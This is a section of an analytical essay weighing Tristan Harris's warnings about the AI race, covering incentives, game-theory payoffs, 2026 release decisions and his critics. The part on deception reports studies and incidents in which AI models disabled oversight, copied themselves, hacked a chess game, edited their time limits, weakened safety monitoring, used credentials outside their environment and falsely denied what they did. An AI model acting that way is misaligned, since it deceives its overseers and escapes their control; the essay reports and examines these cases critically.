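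Researchers could test the part of Harris's claim about interruption more directly. Fitz and colleagues suggest changing notifications for whole teams or organisations, which would also change what colleagues expect of each other. Scoring those teams' decisions as well as their moods would provide the kind of evidence that Harris's larger claim lacks.

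## From 2023 to 2026: the warning about racing to deploy AI

Harris argues that AI companies, like social media companies before them, lower their standards because they fear their rivals will not wait. Since 2023 he has made this case on stage, on television and on many podcasts, but apparently not on *TED Radio Hour*.

### Where Harris has talked about AI

NPR does not name Harris in its listings of *TED Radio Hour* episodes from September 2024 to mid-March 2025, late June 2025 to early May 2026, or 11 September to 20 November 2026. He could still have appeared in a segment on AI, because some descriptions leave out the guests and the listings don't cover 2023 or most of 2024 and have gaps in spring 2025 and summer 2026.

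*How I Built This* is the programme most easily mistaken for *TED Radio Hour*, because its host, Guy Raz, presented *TED Radio Hour* when Harris was a guest. In *The peril (and promise) of AI with Tristan Harris* (2024), the first of two *How I Built This* episodes, Raz and Harris discuss whether AI threatens the whole world. *Beyond the Talk* (2025) is from *TED Talks Daily*, a separate TED podcast hosted by Elise Hu. Harris has also appeared on public television, in GZERO World's *The Dangers of Unchecked AI* (2025), and on NPR's news programming.

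Harris says he turned his attention to AI in January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He says people inside the major AI laboratories called his team at the Center for Humane Technology because they were worried about the arms race between their companies. That March he and Aza Raskin gave a presentation called "The AI Dilemma". They described social media, whose feeds run on recommendation algorithms, as humanity's first contact with AI, and chatbots as the second.

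### The possible, the probable and the narrow path

Harris set out the argument most fully in a TED talk in Vancouver on 9 April 2025. *The Narrow Path* (Harris, 2025), an edited text of the talk, begins by distinguishing what a technology could do for people (the possible) from what its makers' incentives are likely to produce (the probable). Social media could have given everyone a voice, but its companies earned money from engagement, so the probable result was addiction, distraction and political division.

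He calls that result a preventable catastrophe and says today's young people are the most anxious and depressed generation of our lifetime. Surveys found rising depression among American teenagers in the 2010s, but researchers disagree about how much of it social media caused. In the experiments described earlier, the adults who cut down on social media felt only slightly better. Looking at incentives helped Harris foresee what companies would build, but it is less clear that it helped him predict how much harm would follow.

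He argues that both the possible and the probable are larger with AI. An advance in general intelligence could speed up every science at once, whereas an advance in rocketry does nothing for biotechnology. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has likened future AI to a country of geniuses in a data centre. Harris imagines a million of them and compares them with the 50 or so Nobel-level scientists who, he says, spent about five years on the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project also employed more than 100,000 other people, many of whom built and ran the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. A million extra geniuses would have finished the calculations sooner, but they would still have had to wait for the plants to produce the uranium.

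Harris sees two probable outcomes, depending on who holds this power. If companies publish their models and governments deregulate ("Let It Rip"), every business and every 16-year-old gets the benefits, but so do fraudsters, hackers and people who want to make biological weapons. He calls this outcome chaos. If governments allow only a few trusted organisations to run powerful AI ("Lock It Down"), those few gain unprecedented wealth and the means to watch everyone else, which he calls dystopia. On the narrow path between them, everyone who holds some of AI's power has a matching responsibility.

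The narrow path gives people a way to judge policies, but Harris doesn't say who should be allowed to own the strongest models, or who would decide whether an owner had behaved responsibly. The two dangers, concentrated power and widespread misuse, can also occur together. A country could face both if a few companies keep their best systems to themselves while anyone can download slightly weaker ones.

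### How far AI systems deceive people

The narrow path depends on people being able to control AI, which Harris doubts. In the talk, he says advanced models lie and scheme when told they will be shut down, cheat when they think they are losing a game, and modify their own code to run longer. He doesn't name the studies, but three well-known ones match these claims.

In December 2024 Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, gave several models a goal and left files suggesting that the developers would interfere with it. Some models tried to switch off their oversight or copy themselves elsewhere, and OpenAI's o1 usually denied it afterwards. In the main tests, however, Apollo had told the models to pursue the goal at all costs, and o1 tried to disable its oversight in only about one run in twenty.

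The chess example needed less prompting. Palisade Research asked models to beat a much stronger chess program, and OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in more than a third of its attempts. The third claim is the least alarming. When an automated research system built by Sakana AI ran out of time on an experiment, it edited the script that set the time limit but did not change its underlying model.

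Harris was therefore right that researchers had seen these behaviours, but he left out how they had set up the tests and how often the models misbehaved. He then described the country of geniuses as "deceptive, power-seeking, and unstable", as if the behaviour were typical. But even a low rate can matter at scale. If agents carry out ten million tasks a day and one in 100,000 goes badly wrong, there will be 100 serious failures a day.

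By 2026, the evidence no longer came only from staged tests. In *Extra*, Toldi (2026) introduces an interview with Harris about disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, whose unreleased models had escaped containment, hacked platforms and stolen the answers to their own tests. ABC News reported that in October OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said the cause might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

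Developers can also reduce such behaviour. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that, in a deliberately weakened test environment, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the environment in 39 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.1 percent for its successor, Mythos 5.2. However, the newer model suspected more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

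### Whether the race is inevitable

Harris argues that companies race to deploy these systems anyway because the reward for building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first outweighs any lawsuit or scandal along the way. AGI means AI that can do most of what people can. As evidence that companies take shortcuts, he says OpenAI has said publicly that it will not hold back dangerous capabilities if other laboratories show no restraint.

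OpenAI's actual policy is more conditional. The company says it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but that it would announce the change and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. OpenAI published this policy six days after the talk, so Harris probably added the sentence when he edited the text. He also calls the model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, the most permissive in helping people make biological weapons. That claim seems to come from Amodei, a competitor, who said at the time that he did not think DeepSeek's models were literally dangerous yet.

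Many people in the industry regard the race as inevitable, and Harris says this belief is self-fulfilling. He asks whether the laws of physics would push AI into society if nobody on Earth wanted it. They would not, but a race can still produce an outcome that nobody wants. In the original two-firm example, both firms prefer mutual restraint but end up acting aggressively.

Harris proposes common knowledge as the remedy. If everyone knows that everyone knows the present path is insane, he says, the rational choice is to coordinate on another. This works when each company would hold back if it were sure the others would too. It fails when a company gains most by going ahead anyway, because two firms in that position already know everything about each other's profits, and knowing it doesn't help them.

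Harris gives three precedents for collective restraint, all of them weaker than he suggests:

- The nuclear test ban, presumably the treaty of 1963, ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere. Both countries went on testing underground, and the world's stock of warheads kept growing until the 1980s.
- The United States and China both restrict the editing of human embryos for pregnancy, but through their own rules, without a treaty. A Chinese scientist still announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, and a Chinese court later jailed him.
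- The Montreal Protocol of 1987 did phase out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A small number of companies made them, and some had substitutes to sell.

An AI company has no comparable substitute for its best model. Harris concedes that AI is "much harder to solve than these examples", but says people have hardly tried.

Harris's proposals are modest by comparison. He would restrict manipulative AI companions for children, make developers liable for defective products, campaign against mass surveillance, and protect whistleblowers. Only liability would directly change what a company earns by cutting corners. Whistleblowers could help indirectly, because companies are more likely to keep an agreement if each can find out when another breaks it. None of these measures would limit how powerful a system a company may build. His reason for urgency, according to TED Talks Daily,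 is an "adaptation crisis" in which laws change more slowly than the technology.

### The incentive to replace workers

Social media companies sold attention, so Harris needed a different account of how AI companies would make money. He told NPR on 30 March 2026 that investors can recover the money they have put into AI only if the companies replace human labour (Inskeep, 2026, *Expert talks about the Pentagon's use of artificial intelligence*). He argued that wages now paid to millions of people would then go to between five and ten firms.

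Harris said OpenAI's stated mission was to do everything a human worker can do. Inskeep quoted its charter, which defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". That is close to Harris's version, though it defines a technology and doesn't commit OpenAI to replacing anyone. The word "only" is harder to defend, because companies also pay for tools that make their staff more productive. Four days later, *TED Radio Hour* ran an episode on whether AI could help workers instead of replacing them. The guests included Tom Gruber, a co-creator of Apple's Siri.

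Harris then turned to politics, citing *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine that applies the economic idea of a resource curse to AI. In a resource curse, a country lives off oil or minerals and its government neglects its people because it no longer needs their work. If most tax revenue came from a few AI companies, Harris asked, why would a government pay for health care or child care? Inskeep objected that people would still vote. Harris replied that they could no longer bargain by withholding their labour, and that this is "the last chance that our political voice will matter". Norway has both oil wealth and a generous welfare state, which suggests that strong institutions can prevent the curse. But Norway had those institutions before it found the oil, and its government still relies on Norwegians' work and taxes.

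As another example of risk, Harris mentioned a university war game in which AI escalated to nuclear weapons "95% of the time". His description matches a study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, in which three models played 21 games against each other. The figure is the share of games in which at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, rather than the share of decisions in which a model chose a nuclear strike.

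The interview also contained evidence against a simple race to the bottom. The Pentagon had dropped Anthropic because the company would not let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. Harris said OpenAI immediately offered to take over, although Inskeep noted that OpenAI had also spoken of restrictions. But Harris believed ChatGPT then had its largest ever loss of subscriptions while Claude's surged. If he was right, customers rewarded restraint, and a company that expects that has less reason to copy its rivals.

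### Three release decisions in 2026

Two leading companies held back finished models in 2026, which shows that companies can resist the pressure to deploy. In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. The model was much better at hacking than its predecessors, and the organisations needed time to secure their software. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

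Neither pause lasted long. On 9 June Anthropic announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that it was releasing a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. These products differed from the ones the companies had held back, so the short delays don't show that either company gave in. Anthropic may have spent the two months building safeguards that made release reasonable.

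Anthropic also had little to lose by waiting two months. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI judged that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. OpenAI's decision is better evidence of restraint because the company faced close competition, though releasing a model that deceived customers would also have hurt it.

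Companies do delay releases, but they have done so briefly and by choice. A tougher test would be whether a company would hold back a dangerous model for a year while a rival sold an equivalent one. Some insiders doubt their own companies would. FOX News Radio's *Extra* (2026) interviewed Harris after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of knowingly gambling with human lives.

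### When fear of a shared loss would stop the race

In October 2026 Harris told Democracy Now! that the race changes once people fear a loss for everyone more than losing to each other. To show when this is true, the table adds two versions of the two-firm example in which a disaster leaves both firms with nothing. The table lists the first firm's profit first.

| | Original example | Disaster only if both are aggressive | Disaster if either is aggressive |
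|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrained | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only the first aggressive | 4, 1 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Both aggressive | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the disaster happens only when both firms are aggressive, a firm does better to hold back against an aggressive rival (a payoff of 1 rather than 0) and to be aggressive against a restrained one (4 rather than 3). Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Both firms want to avoid the disaster, but each has a reason to appear reckless so that the other gives way.

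Harris is right if any aggression causes the disaster. In that case, a restrained firm earns 3 instead of 0 when its rival is also restrained, and its choice makes no difference when its rival is aggressive. Restraint is never the worse choice, so a firm that thinks its rival might hold back should do the same.

Real executives don't know whether disaster will come. Suppose the risk is the same whether one firm races or both do. If its rival holds back, a firm that races can expect 4 multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster, which is more than the 3 it would earn by also holding back as long as the risk is below 25 percent. If its rival races, the firm faces the same risk whatever it does. Without a disaster, it earns 2 by racing and 1 by holding back, so it races however high the risk is. Extinction would be far worse than earning nothing, which lowers the 25 percent threshold but doesn't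 change the firm's choice when its rival races.

Fear of a shared loss therefore restrains a company only if its leaders believe that holding back makes the loss less likely. People who expect a rival to build the dangerous system anyway may carry on even if they are terrified. In the talk, Harris describes AI developers as thinking this way, that someone else will build it if they don't. An agreement could change their minds only if it let them check that their rivals had stopped.

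### Altman, Gebru and the differences from social media

*TED Radio Hour* also featured a prominent opponent of Harris's view, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman. The episode, broadcast on 19 December 2025, featured his conversation with Chris Anderson at the TED conference where Harris had spoken. According to NPR, Altman believes that AI's rewards outweigh its risks. On stage he also defended releasing systems step by step, arguing that developers learn from real use how to make them safe while the stakes are still fairly low.

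Altman's argument is a serious reply to Harris, since a laboratory can't foresee everything that hundreds of millions of users will try. But it depends on mistakes being visible and repairable. A company can correct a chatbot that flatters its users, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, or undo an attack on a hospital. The argument also weakens as the systems grow more capable, because the stakes rise. Altman also has a financial interest in continued releases.

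Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after leaving Google, has a different objection. She argues that talk of AI wiping out humanity distracts from harm companies already do, such as exploiting workers who label data, taking artists' work and building systems that discriminate. In her view, such talk also flatters the companies by making their products sound almost all-powerful. In March 2023 she and three co-authors made this case in a reply to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

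This criticism partly applies to Harris. He relies on an image from the head of an AI company to describe AI's power, and he says little in the talk about people AI has already hurt. But he does discuss fraud, surveillance and children's AI companions, and his proposals on liability and whistleblowers would help with present harms as well as future ones. The incidents of 2026 also make it harder to dismiss loss of control as a fantasy that serves the industry.

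Much of Harris's argument depends on AI companies resembling social media companies, but neither critic addresses whether they do. One difference favours the AI companies, because someone who pays for an AI model every month will probably cancel if it wastes their time, whereas Facebook could profit from time its users regretted. Chatbots funded by advertising or sold as companions would bring back the incentive Facebook had. Satisfying customers also does not protect anyone else, such as a worker whom a customer replaces with AI or the victim of a scam.

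Harris says that with AI, countries are also racing each other for military and economic advantage. A government can regulate every AI company at home and still worry about companies abroad. With social media, by contrast, regulators could restrain every platform in their market without fear of falling behind, because no country thought it needed the most addictive news feed to defend itself.

The race to AGI may also have an end, unlike the contest for attention, which starts again every day. If the first company to build AGI gained a permanent lead, its rivals could not retaliate later for a broken agreement, so the temptation to break one would be greatest just before AGI was built. If the lead lasted only a few months, as leads in AI have tended to so far, the companies would keep competing and restraint would be easier to sustain.
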